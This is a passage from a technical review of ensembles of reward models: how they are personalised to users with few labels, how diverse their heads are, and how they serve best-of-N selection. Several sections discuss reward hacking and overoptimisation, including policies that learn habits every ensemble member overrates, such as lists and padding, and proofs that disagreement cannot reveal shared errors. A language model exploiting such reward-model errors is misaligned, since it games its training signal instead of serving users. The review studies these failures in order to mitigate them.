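Training one model on the population's own comparisons raises accuracy by about 5 points over the released reward model. Personalising that model with MRM adds another 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 or 1.3 on the Reddit data. So most of the benefit comes from learning what this group tends to like, which a single head can do. LoRe, the shared basis with non-negative weights, scores a point below the single model on PRISM, where each person supplies very few labels, and beats it by less than a point on Reddit. PAL is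 worse than the single model everywhere.

The bottom row overstates the benefit of adapting, because it uses embeddings from a newer Skywork model and the single Bradley-Terry model doesn't. It is also the only row that Cai and colleagues mark as significantly better than the best competing method.

The people in the training half allow a comparison without the problem of unequal labels. The single model also trained on their comparisons, so both methods had the same data about them and differed only in whether they used the identity of the person who made each choice. MRM with the same embeddings still led, but only by 0.5 points on PRISM and 0.9 on Reddit.

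It's also unclear how much of that lead comes from adapting to individuals. One gradient step changes MRM's weights very little, and the ablations don't include a control that keeps the shared starting weights for every new user. Accuracy on new users rises as they supply more examples, so adaptation contributes something. Replacing the two basis functions with one small network lowers accuracy on PRISM from 64.9% to 63.8%, slightly below the plain Bradley-Terry model, so having two functions seems to help this training method.

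Cai and colleagues put some emphasis on the users whom the models serve worst. On PRISM, MRM's average accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users is 37.9%, which is below chance but higher than its rivals' accuracy. This low figure is weak evidence that some people have unusual tastes, because each person's test data come from about three conversations. If everyone had ten test pairs and the model were right 65% of the time for each person, luck alone would put the bottom tenth at about 37%.

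These tests also don't establish how much accuracy could improve. An annotator who compares the same two summaries a month apart may not choose the same one, and no personal model can reliably predict choices that the person wouldn't repeat. Without a measure of that consistency, it is unclear whether a one-point gain is most of the possible improvement on these datasets or only a small part of it.

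## Whether the heads differ enough, and in the right ways

Reweighting the heads can't help anyone if they all rank responses the same way. It helps a particular user only if some weighting comes close to that user's preferences. Papers on reward ensembles use "diversity" for several different properties, and an ensemble can have some of them and still be useless for adaptation.

### Four meanings of diversity

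The weakest way heads can differ is in the scores they give the same response. In the question about leaves, the head (2, 1) scores responses A, B, C and D at 2.0, 1.6, 1.9 and 0.5. A head that triples those scores and adds 5 gives 11.0, 9.8, 10.7 and 6.5. Both heads still rank the responses A, C, B, D, and so does every non-negative mixture of the two.

The weights matter only if the heads rank some pairs differently. Even then, the labels may not give one head more weight than another. If one head gets only A and C in the wrong order and another gets only B and D in the wrong order, each agrees with the botany student on five of the six pairs. The student's labels on randomly chosen pairs would then, on average, leave the two heads with equal weights.

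If the heads differ in accuracy on the target, labels can distinguish them, but even the best mixture may misrank some responses. A user who cares only about friendliness would order the responses B, C, D, A. The head (2, 1) gets two of this user's six pairs right and the head (1, 2) gets five, so a few labels would favour (1, 2). But, as before, no non-negative mixture of the two heads ranks D above A, so the ensemble lacks coverage for this user.

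A head's accuracy also depends as much on the preference data it is tested on as on the head itself. The forum post *Do Reward Models Encode What Their Labels Claim* tested a reward model with 19 labelled heads. On RewardBench and HelpSteer2, 17 or 18 of the heads predicted the preferred response better than chance. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, only one did, which is about as many as would pass by luck with 19 heads and the usual 5% significance threshold.

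Researchers often compare only the heads' scores, without checking how the heads rank responses. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, put ten linear heads on one frozen Gemma-2B backbone and trained them on the same comparisons. On every part of RewardBench, the median variance of the ten scores for a response was above 3.8, which is a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses also varied from head to head, so the heads didn't differ only by constant offsets. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the heads learned meaningfully different preferences. But two heads with gaps of 6 and 2 points both score the same response higher, so this result doesn't show that the heads rank pairs differently.

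Much of the variation between heads may also come from their random initial weights rather than from training. The heads trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which, with the optimiser used, can move each weight by about 0.02 at most. Random initial weights in a layer of this width are typically about that large.

### HyRe's heads on RewardBench

Lee and colleagues took a 100-head ensemble on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, adapted it to each of 21 RewardBench subsets with 20 labels, and recorded four statistics. The table averages them by type of subset.

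| Subsets | Effective number of heads | Largest weight | Disagreement | Accuracy spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (6) | 69 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary chat (4) | 38 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics (1) | 38 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Safety (5) | 36 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Instruction following, LLMBar (5) | 25 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| All 21 | 43 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.73 |

The effective number of heads is exp(−Σ w_k log w_k), which equals m when m heads share the weight equally. Lee and colleagues interpret the average of 43 to mean that about 43 of the 100 heads carry meaningful weight. But the effective number measures how uneven the weights are. It isn't a count of heads, and it doesn't show that the heads with meaningful weight suit the target. If all 100 heads were equally good and each independently got a random 16% of the labels wrong, then after 20 labels luck alone would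 reduce the effective number to about 44 and give the top head about 8% of the weight, both close to the averages in the table. Reweighting also raises accuracy on pairs outside the adaptation set, which is better evidence that it finds suitable heads.

The paper calls its disagreement figure "pairwise", but the figure compares each head with the ensemble. On average, a head ranks 19% of the pairs differently from the ensemble. If the heads disagree with the ensemble independently, two heads would disagree with each other on about 31% of the pairs.

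That is a lot of disagreement, but most of it is probably error rather than a difference in taste. The code subsets pair working code with faulty code, so when a head disagrees with the ensemble, as the average head does on 15% of these pairs, one of them is wrong. Disagreement is highest on LLMBar, whose pairs are designed to mislead evaluators but still have a better answer. RewardBench favours pairs with a verifiable answer, so it is a poor test of whether heads differ in taste. Disagreement on pairs that divide human annotators would be a more useful measure.

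Lee and colleagues also observe that the weight concentrates on fewer heads where disagreement is higher, and they describe those heads as more reliable. Some of this concentration would occur whether or not those heads are reliable, because greater disagreement makes the heads' error counts vary more, which makes the weights more uneven.

Accuracy spread is the accuracy of the best head minus that of the worst, so it depends on only two of the 100 heads. On a subset of prompts that ask for offensive content, the spread is 1.0, which means one head got every pair right and another got every pair wrong. The average head disagrees with the ensemble on only 15% of these pairs, so the head that fails is an outlier. The spread is lowest on LLMBar, where disagreement is highest.

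A head that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, if the system can reverse its predictions. HyRe can't, because it doesn't allow negative weights. After 20 labels, a head with 20 errors has about two billionths the weight of a head with none. The always-wrong head does no harm, but it widens the spread without improving coverage for this target.

### How close the best weights come to the target

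Coverage is harder to measure, because it requires finding the best weights for each target. The hindsight weights for RewardBench approximate it, and Lee and colleagues also report the best single head chosen in hindsight. These are the overall RewardBench accuracies:

| Reward model | Equal weights | 10 labels | Best head in hindsight | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 84.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 90.0 |
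| Gemma 2, 2B | 87.1 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Skywork, 8B | 94.0 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.2 |

Weights chosen using ten labels achieve between a third and a half of the improvement that the best weights would bring, so on average the ensembles contain better mixtures than can be found with ten labels. The shortage of labels also explains the Gemma 2 ensemble's poor result on Chat Hard, where the best weights would have scored 83.4, compared with 77.2 for the original model.

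Hindsight overstates coverage, though. Some RewardBench subsets have fewer than 100 pairs, and 100 adjustable weights can partly fit the peculiarities of so few.

For some targets, the heads' coverage limits performance even with the best choice in hindsight. On the harmless XSTest questions, ten labels give 90.3%, the same as in hindsight. On DoNotAnswer, where the better response is always a refusal, ten labels give 71.3% and hindsight gives only 76.5%. No weighting of these heads reliably follows this simple rule, however many labels are used.

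The most direct test of coverage is synthetic. Lee and colleagues trained ensembles on pooled labels from simulated people, each of whom divides a square with a different straight line. They measured the highest agreement an ensemble could reach with a labeller left out of training. This agreement rose as they increased the strength of the frozen random functions. A similar test with real people would need many comparisons from each person, half to find that person's best weights and half to score them. The Reddit summaries would be suitable because they include thousands of comparisons per person.

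Coverage also depends on the number of independent ways the heads differ, which can be far smaller than the number of heads. Imagine 100 heads that differ only in how much they reward length. They would disagree on many pairs, and their accuracies would vary from user to user, but no weighting of them could serve someone who wants humour. Lee and colleagues suggest detecting this by applying principal component analysis to the heads' predictions. In this example, nearly all the variation would lie along one component.

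Their small example has three models that predict the outcomes of five inputs:

| Model | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 3 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The average prediction is ½ for every input. Measuring disagreement one input at a time shows that the models agree on input 5, but misses the links between the other four. Each model's predictions for inputs 1 and 2 are equally far from ½ in opposite directions, and the same is true of inputs 3 and 4. The models therefore differ in only two independent ways, and labels for inputs 1 and 3 would provide as much information about them as labels for all five inputs.

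### Why one ensemble did not respond to labels

Luo and colleagues adapted Shared-Base, their version of HyRe's ensemble, with 20 different sets of labels for each target, and the choice of labels had no visible effect on its accuracy. The standard deviation was 0.000 for every target. Each RPR target has about 100 test pairs or fewer, and if even one of the 20 label sets had changed the result on one pair in 100, the standard deviation would have been 0.002.

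They suggest that the heads lack diversity, and a full collapse would explain the result.

The update may also have been too weak to reveal the differences that existed between heads. Luo and colleagues average the log loss, whereas HyRe adds up errors. With averaging, if two heads' average losses differ by 0.1, their weights differ by only about 10%, however many labels the user supplies.

A weak update can't be the whole explanation, because the same update did affect untrained random heads. Their accuracy varied between adaptation sets, with standard deviations of up to 10 points. But random heads are much more sensitive to small changes in the weights, because they point in all directions and nearly cancel out when mixed equally, so a slight imbalance can determine what remains. Trained heads share a large component that no reweighting removes.

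Weights of 0.525 and 0.475 differ by about 10%. Applying them to the heads (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (1.525, 1.475), almost the same as the equal mixture (1.5, 1.5). Applying them to the opposite heads (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gives (0.05, 0), and swapping the weights reverses every ranking. The trained heads could therefore differ somewhat without this update having a visible effect.

The frozen random functions in Shared-Base may also have been too weak. Lee and colleagues multiplied theirs by 100, but the appendix on Shared-Base does not give its scale. Shared-Base also trained for about 34,000 steps (one pass over 550,000 comparisons in batches of 16), compared with 5,000 for HyRe. Longer training gives the trained parts more time to cancel the frozen ones.

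The accuracies fit this account. On every target, Shared-Base was within three points of a single head trained on the same data. But in HyRe's comparison of weighting methods, the single model was far less accurate than the equal-weight ensemble, probably because strong random functions still affected each head's scores.

It therefore seems most likely that the heads nearly collapsed, because the frozen functions were weak or training was long, and that the mild update hid whatever differences were left. Measuring how often two Shared-Base heads rank a test pair differently would settle whether this is right. Until someone reports that figure, the comparison is only weak evidence of how HyRe's heads would have done at their usual scale.

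### Ways of keeping heads apart

Frozen random functions make heads differ in ways that have no particular connection to what people disagree about. A repulsion term, which rewards heads for differing, has the same weakness and can also push heads to contradict the labels. Suppose two heads each give the right response a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05. Lowering one head's probability to 5% raises its loss to 3.0. If the reward for disagreeing exceeds about 2.9, training will make that head wrong on a pair with a clear answer. This could have caused the accuracy problems in HyRe's early experiments.

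Some repulsion methods avoid direct conflict with the training labels. One that Lee and colleagues cite applies the repulsion term only to inputs unlike the training data, which have no labels. Another pushes the heads' gradients apart, which encourages the heads to rely on different features of the input.

A gentler approach is to keep each head close to its own random starting point. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, use an ensemble to decide which responses are worth labelling. They add two terms to each head's Bradley-Terry loss:

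γ·[r_k(x, chosen) + r_k(x, rejected)]² + ζ·‖θ_k − θ_k(start)‖².

Here θ_k is the list of head k's parameters, γ is 0.01, and ζ starts at 1.0 and shrinks as data collection proceeds.

The γ term corrects for heads that rank responses the same way but score them differently. Melikidze and colleagues treat the standard deviation of the heads' scores as uncertainty. If one head scores two responses at 2 and 1 and another scores them at 7 and 6, the heads agree on the difference, but the standard deviation is large. The γ term pulls each pair of scores towards opposite values, here 0.5 and −0.5 for both heads, which removes the false uncertainty. Reweighting doesn't need this correction, because a constant offset never changes a ranking.

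The ζ term is meant to prevent collapse and is closely related to HyRe's frozen functions. If a linear head is h = t + p, where t is trained and p is frozen, then penalizing ‖t‖² is the same as penalizing ‖h − p‖², the squared distance from the random starting point. HyRe's preference heads train without such a penalty.

Letting ζ shrink makes sense if the heads are all estimating one true quality score, because they should agree once there is enough data to determine it. But if the heads are meant to represent lasting differences between people, shrinking ζ would be a mistake, because more data would erase the differences that the weights depend on.

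*ActiveUltraFeedback* offers some evidence about what these heads disagree on. One of its selection rules picks the pair of responses whose comparison is most uncertain. A language-model judge gave the responses it picked an average of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for responses picked at random. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the lower average to small, older language models, whose answers are sometimes good and often bad. Heads that disagree about how good these answers are can help in choosing what to label, but they wouldn't help a user with unusual tastes.

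Principal components are at right angles by construction, so no two directions can duplicate each other. But 100 random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, so any advantage over random heads has to come from which directions the analysis picks out.

Some of those directions match recognisable preferences. For each RPR attribute, Luo and colleagues picked the best of their top 100 heads on the 2-billion-parameter backbone. The best heads scored 79.8% on user-friendliness and 96.4% on humour, compared with 50.6% and 69.0% for a trained single head. Choosing the best head on the test data inflates these scores, but not by enough to explain them, because the best of 100 heads guessing at random on about 90 pairs would typically score about 63%.

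Mixing the heads widened the coverage further. With five labels, the adapted ensemble beat the best single head on four of the five attributes, even though that head had been chosen in hindsight. However, the weights for storytelling had a correlation of about 0.87 with those for humour and linguistic creativity, so the ensemble barely distinguishes the three.

### Many heads and few labels

More heads can improve coverage, but they also make it more likely that an unsuitable head looks good by luck. A head whose outputs are random has a 1 in 32 chance of matching five labels. Among 100 such heads with independent outputs, about three will match all five on average, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will.

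Suppose one head's output always matches the user's choices and every other head's output is random. The table shows roughly what share of the total weight HyRe's update would give the matching head.

| Labels | Good head among 100 | Good head among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 26% |
| 5 | 6% | 43% |
| 10 | 31% | 83% |
| 20 | 95% | over 99% |

The guessing heads' scores would partly cancel out, so the ensemble could rank better than these weights suggest. Real heads do better than guessing, so more of them would get all five labels right. If each head were right about a typical pair 80% of the time, about 33 of 100 would do so. Five labels on ordinary pairs would therefore rule out the worst heads but do little to separate the rest.

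A smaller ensemble helps only if it still contains the good head, and ten heads drawn at random from 100 would contain it one time in ten. Lee and colleagues tested this trade-off by randomly sampling HyRe's heads, without retraining, and measuring accuracy on ten RewardBench subsets.

| Heads | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 20 labels | Gain from 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
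| 10 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 1.3 |

Adding heads never lowered accuracy here, even with one label. Most of the benefit comes from the first 25 heads. Going from 25 to 100 adds 0.2 points with equal weights and 0.6 points with 20 labels, so the extra heads help more when there are enough labels to choose among them. With five or ten heads, accuracy stops rising after about five to ten labels. The results for five heads are uncertain by up to 1.9 points because accuracy depends heavily on which five are drawn.

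Luo and colleagues, using principal components, found instead that results were unstable with only three labels and that fewer heads could do better. They suggest that three labels are too few to weight many heads correctly. This fits the calculation above, since about 12 of 100 heads guessing at random would get all three labels right.

The two results are compatible because shrinking the two ensembles removes different kinds of heads. HyRe's heads have no order, so a random cut removes good and bad heads alike and leaves fewer to average out the frozen random parts. Principal components are ordered by variance, and most of the high-performing ones were among the first 40, so keeping only the leading components removes mostly weak heads. With more labels, the larger ensemble overtook the smaller one, and accuracy levelled off at about 100 heads.

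## Selecting and generating responses with an ensemble

Unlike tests of pairwise accuracy, best-of-N and guided decoding choose responses for their high scores, so they tend to pick ones the reward model overrates. An ensemble might help, because a response that one member overrates may get ordinary scores from the others.

Most research on reward ensembles has studied this use, and it treats all disagreement between members as error. This can conflict with fitting the weights to a user, which treats some of the disagreement as differences in taste.

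### Mean, worst-case and variance-penalised scores

Suppose J members give a response the scores r₁, …, r_J. There are three common ways to combine them:

- The mean score is R = (1/J) Σ r_k.
- The worst-case score is the lowest of the r_k.
- The variance-penalised score is R − λ·(1/J) Σ (r_k − R)², where λ sets the price of disagreement.

Here are two responses with invented scores from five members, using λ = 0.5:

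| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | **0.9** | **1.00** |
| Q | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 3.6 | **1.2** | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The mean selects Q because the fifth member gives it a very high score, while the other rules select P. P is the better choice if the fifth member has made a mistake. But if the fifth member is the only one that matches the user, the user wants Q, and the cautious rules reject it because only one member scores it very highly.

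A developer could also use the user's weights in the penalty, replacing R with Σ w_k r_k and the variance with the weighted variance around it. The penalty then applies only to disagreement among members that carry weight for this user. With a weight of 0.9 on the fifth member and 0.025 on each of the others, Q scores 2.9 and P about 1.0. The early experiments on ensembles all assume one true quality score, so they don't test this version.

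The cautious rules also require the ensemble members' scores to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. The mean doesn't require this, because a constant offset in one member's scores shifts the mean of every response equally.

### Experiments with five members

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) compared all three rules. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human raters, who would have been too expensive for hundreds of thousands of responses. It labelled the training comparisons and later measured the true quality of the selected responses. The ensemble's five members were much smaller, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which changed the initial values of the head and the order of the data.

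In one version of the experiment, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They ran best-of-N with N up to 12,500. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the single members' average. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%, though the figure in the abstract is 70%. These percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero, so the shapes of the curves are more informative. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as N grew under the mean rule, but not under the worst-case or variance-penalised rules.

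In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

This setup favours ensembles. The gold model is also a neural network trained on preferences, so it may share some of the members' errors, and any shared errors would be measured as quality.

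### Members that share a pretraining run

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Helping or Herding?* how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

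Eisenstein and colleagues also had the other reward models score each selected response. Models from the same pretraining run as the one that selected the response scored it higher than the others did, so the selected responses scored well partly because of errors shared by reward models from the same pretraining run.

The table shows how often the selected summary beat one from the unaligned language model, as judged by a bigger T5 reward model. The ensemble results use mean scores and the largest members.

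| Selector | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five members from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five members from five pretraining runs | **90.0%** |

The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test using PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on that data, as the judge. Single models were again clearly worse than ensembles for summaries and helpful dialogue. Separate pretraining had a significant advantage only for summaries. The mean usually did as well as any other rule, unlike in the noisy-label experiment of Coste and colleagues. The best rule therefore probably depends on how noisy the labels are.

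The result for a shared pretraining run is more relevant to systems that adapt to users. Each of those five members had its own fine-tuned copy of the backbone. HyRe's 100 heads all use the same representation, so they probably share even more of their errors.

Separate pretraining didn't prevent every failure either. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensembles for reinforcement learning, the language models learned habits that every member rewarded:

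- About half of the helpful answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. They warn that epistemic neural networks may have the same weakness, and HyRe's design comes from work on these networks.

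### Several heads or several full models

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three linear heads on one backbone with three full reward models. Both ensembles used the lowest of their three scores. The backbones had 1.3 billion parameters, and the researchers measured quality with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

In long runs of reinforcement learning, the gold score under a single reward model rose and then fell. Using three heads largely prevented the fall, and the resulting gold scores, averaged over three seeds, were similar to those from three full models. Training the heads also took one pass over the data instead of three.

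As shown earlier, a weighted sum of linear heads on one backbone is just another linear head, but the minimum of several linear heads isn't linear. This is why a worst-case rule could select the cautious partial answer to the risky question when no weighted sum could. A shared-backbone ensemble can therefore select responses that no single linear head could, as long as it doesn't combine the scores with a weighted sum.

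The experiment provides less evidence about shared errors. If the full models all started from the same pretrained network, as the heads did, both ensembles inherited any errors that network had. Ahmed and colleagues also tested only reinforcement learning, so it isn't certain that heads match full models in best-of-N sampling.

### How many members a correlated ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, provide a theory for these results. They write each member's score as the response's true quality plus an error, after setting aside any offset that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Let every member's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two members. The error in the mean score then has variance

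v = σ²·[1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J.

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/J. So J correlated members are worth as much as

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As J grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

When the correlation ρ between members' errors is 0.6, increasing the ensemble from 5 to 100 members adds almost nothing. Two excellent reward models will have highly correlated scores because both track quality, but their errors could still be independent.

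Afrin and Shihab then bound the loss from choosing with imperfect scores. In best-of-N, the loss (or regret) is the quality of the best of the N responses minus the quality of the selected one. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with variance v, then

expected regret ≤ 2·√(2v·log N).

The selected response scores at least as high as the best response, so its quality can be lower only by as much as its error is larger. The regret therefore can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the N responses. On average, the largest error is at most √(2v·log N) and the smallest is at least −√(2v·log N).

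Going from 16 responses to 256 doubles log N and raises the bound on the risk by 41%. Using 100 reward models instead of one, at ρ = 0.6, lowers the bound by only 22%, so sampling modestly more responses can undo the benefit of the whole ensemble.

The bound is a very loose guarantee, though. If σ = 1 and true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the bound for 16 responses and 100 members at ρ = 0.6 is 3.7. The best of 16 responses is on average only 1.8 above the mean, so choosing at random would satisfy the bound. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with Gaussian errors, average regret never exceeded 12% of the bound.

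If quality and errors are Gaussian, the average quality of the selected response is the average quality of the best response divided by √(1 + v), where v is the variance of the errors in units where quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Selector, N = 16 | Error variance v | Average quality of the selected response |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 1.25 |
| 100 members, ρ = 0.6 | 0.604 | 1.39 |
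| 100 members, ρ = 0 | 0.01 | 1.76 |

The correlated ensemble achieves slightly more than a quarter of the improvement that an independent one would. In this model, quality keeps rising with N however large the errors are, so Gaussian errors reduce the benefit of search but never cause overoptimisation. Quality falls only if the errors have heavier tails or grow as responses become more unusual, as in the runs where half the answers became lists.

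### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that measuring disagreement among an ensemble's members can't detect an error that all the members share, so a high score may be wrong even when they all agree on it.

Suppose every ensemble member gives a padded answer a score of 2. The answer's true quality might be 2, or it might be 1 with every member overrating it by 1. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. More generally, adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

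Averaging the scores of an ensemble's reward models reduces their independent errors but leaves any shared error unchanged. Only the independent errors make the models disagree. The models can therefore disagree widely when their average score is good, or agree closely when it is badly wrong.

Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings, a checkable answer or a separate judge. A judge also makes errors, which distort the measurement. Suppose the members' errors and the judge's errors are all random and independent, with variance 1. Subtracting the judge's rating from every member's score puts the same judge error into all the differences. The members' errors then appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and 100 independent members appear equivalent to about two.

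If two judges' errors are independent, computing the members' errors against each judge and taking the covariance between the two sets can remove the distortion. This worked in a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, but finding two such judges is harder. They tried two reward models from different families, whose ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The judges therefore didn't agree on which responses were better for the open-ended prompts, where personal preferences matter most.

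### Tests on real evaluators

Afrin and Shihab also measured an ensemble of four reward models from three model families, using a held-out reward model as the judge. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent reward models. The judge's errors could make that figure too low, for the reason just given.

With 32 responses per prompt, increasing the ensemble from one member to four cut its overestimation of the selected response by 33% for one language model and 46% for another. Regret fell by only 10% and 16%, respectively. Adding members can therefore reduce overestimation much more than it improves selection.

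A cleaner experiment used school mathematics problems with known answers. Afrin and Shihab tested every subset of five reward models on the same 32 responses to each of 120 test problems. On average, all five together selected a correct response 2.8 percentage points more often than one model, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points.

| Rule for combining five members | Correct response selected |
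|---|---|
| Best single member, chosen on other problems | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Worst case | 10.8% |
| Variance-aware weights | 10.8% |
| Best possible choice | 36.7% |

One problem is worth 0.8 points, so the rules for combining several members are practically tied. None comes close to the best possible choice. The language model was tiny and solved only 3% of problems per attempt, which makes this a hard test for any selector. The weights were also meant to reduce error in a single quality score, so their failure to beat the mean doesn't show that weights fitted to a user would fail.

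### What a large ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens as members are added indefinitely. They treat each member as a random draw from a training procedure, for example with a new seed each time. Let r̄ be the average reward function the procedure would produce over infinitely many runs. They align the language model to the mean reward of n members under a KL penalty, as in the target distribution for guided decoding.

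As n grows, the language model's true reward converges to that of a model aligned to r̄. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of members halves it. If r̄ equals the true reward, the ensemble approaches the best result possible under the penalty. If every run has the same bias, the ensemble approaches the result of optimising the biased reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain the shared failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

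The constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion. The theorem therefore shows what the ensemble converges to as it grows, but doesn't guarantee that five or even 100 members will get close. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles.

For a user with unusual tastes, r̄ is normally biased, because heads trained on pooled comparisons converge on what the pooled annotators prefer. Adding more equally weighted heads brings the system closer to the population's preference but does not change its distance from the user's.

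### What fitting a user costs in error averaging

Afrin and Shihab note that their bound holds for any fixed weights if v is replaced by the variance of the weighted error. We can therefore calculate the penalty for using a user's weights. The result below is derived, not measured.

Let the weights sum to 1, and let every head's error have variance σ² and every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the weighted error is

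Var = σ²·Σ w_k² + ρσ²·Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k.

Since the weights sum to 1, the products w_j w_k over all pairs with j ≠ k add up to 1 − Σw². Substituting this gives

Var = σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)·Σw²].

Σw² is smallest, at 1/J, when all J heads have equal weight. Fitting the weights to a user concentrates them on fewer heads, which raises Σw², so averaging reduces the error less. The table gives the standard deviation of the ensemble's error relative to that of one head.

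| Weights on 100 heads | Σw² | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Equal on 43, zero on the rest | 0.023 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Half on one, the rest shared equally | 0.253 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| All on one | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

HyRe's weights on RewardBench were, on average, about as concentrated as if 43 heads shared all the weight equally. This concentration raises the error by about half if the heads' errors are nearly independent, but by almost nothing if they are strongly correlated, because averaging then does little to reduce the error. HyRe draws each head's frozen random functions independently, which lowers the correlation and makes averaging more valuable. The large gap between a single model and the equal-weight ensemble in HyRe's comparison of weighting methods also suggests that averaging is valuable here.

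In return, reweighting can favour heads that suit the user. The formula omits this benefit because it assumes that all heads are equally good. With ρ = 0.6, putting all the weight on the best-fitting head beats equal weights only if that head's error variance, measured against the user's own preference, is less than about 60% of a typical head's. Moderate reweighting can beat equal weights with a smaller advantage, since it keeps some of the averaging.

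Neither averaging nor reweighting the heads removes an error they all share. If every head scores lists 0.5 points too high, so does every mixture whose weights sum to 1. A user who dislikes lists can therefore still get too many lists, however many labels they supply.

### Best-of-N with fitted weights

A gain in pairwise accuracy is only a rough guide to whether people get better responses when an ensemble selects them with fitted weights. On Personalized RewardBench, the rank correlation between accuracy and best-of-16 quality was weak.

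Lee and colleagues tested HyRe's selections on a public dataset of human-rated summaries. The ensemble chose among several existing summaries of the same post, and its choice won if the human ratings favored it. A random choice wins 50% of the time.

| Weights | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 61.4% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 60.0% |
| HyRe, 2 labels | 61.7% |
| HyRe, 4 labels | 62.4% |
| HyRe, 8 labels | 63.1% |
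| HyRe, 16 labels | **63.5%** |

With sixteen labels, HyRe scores 2.1 points higher than equal weights. Lee and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant over more than 4,000 comparisons. They also write that HyRe consistently beats equal weights, but with one label it is 1.4 points behind. Reduced averaging across heads can't explain that drop, because a single label raises Σw² from 0.010 to at most 0.013. More likely, one label is too unreliable to show which heads are better.

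The result is encouraging because people rather than another reward model rated the summaries. But the table doesn't include a single-head reward model. The equally weighted ensemble was less accurate than the original model in several of HyRe's tests, so beating equal weights by 2 points doesn't show that the ensemble selects better summaries than the reward model it was built from. The test also involves little search, since the ensemble chose from a fixed set of summaries. A developer who samples hundreds of responses would give it many more chances to pick one that it overrates.

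### Calibrating weights on the selected responses

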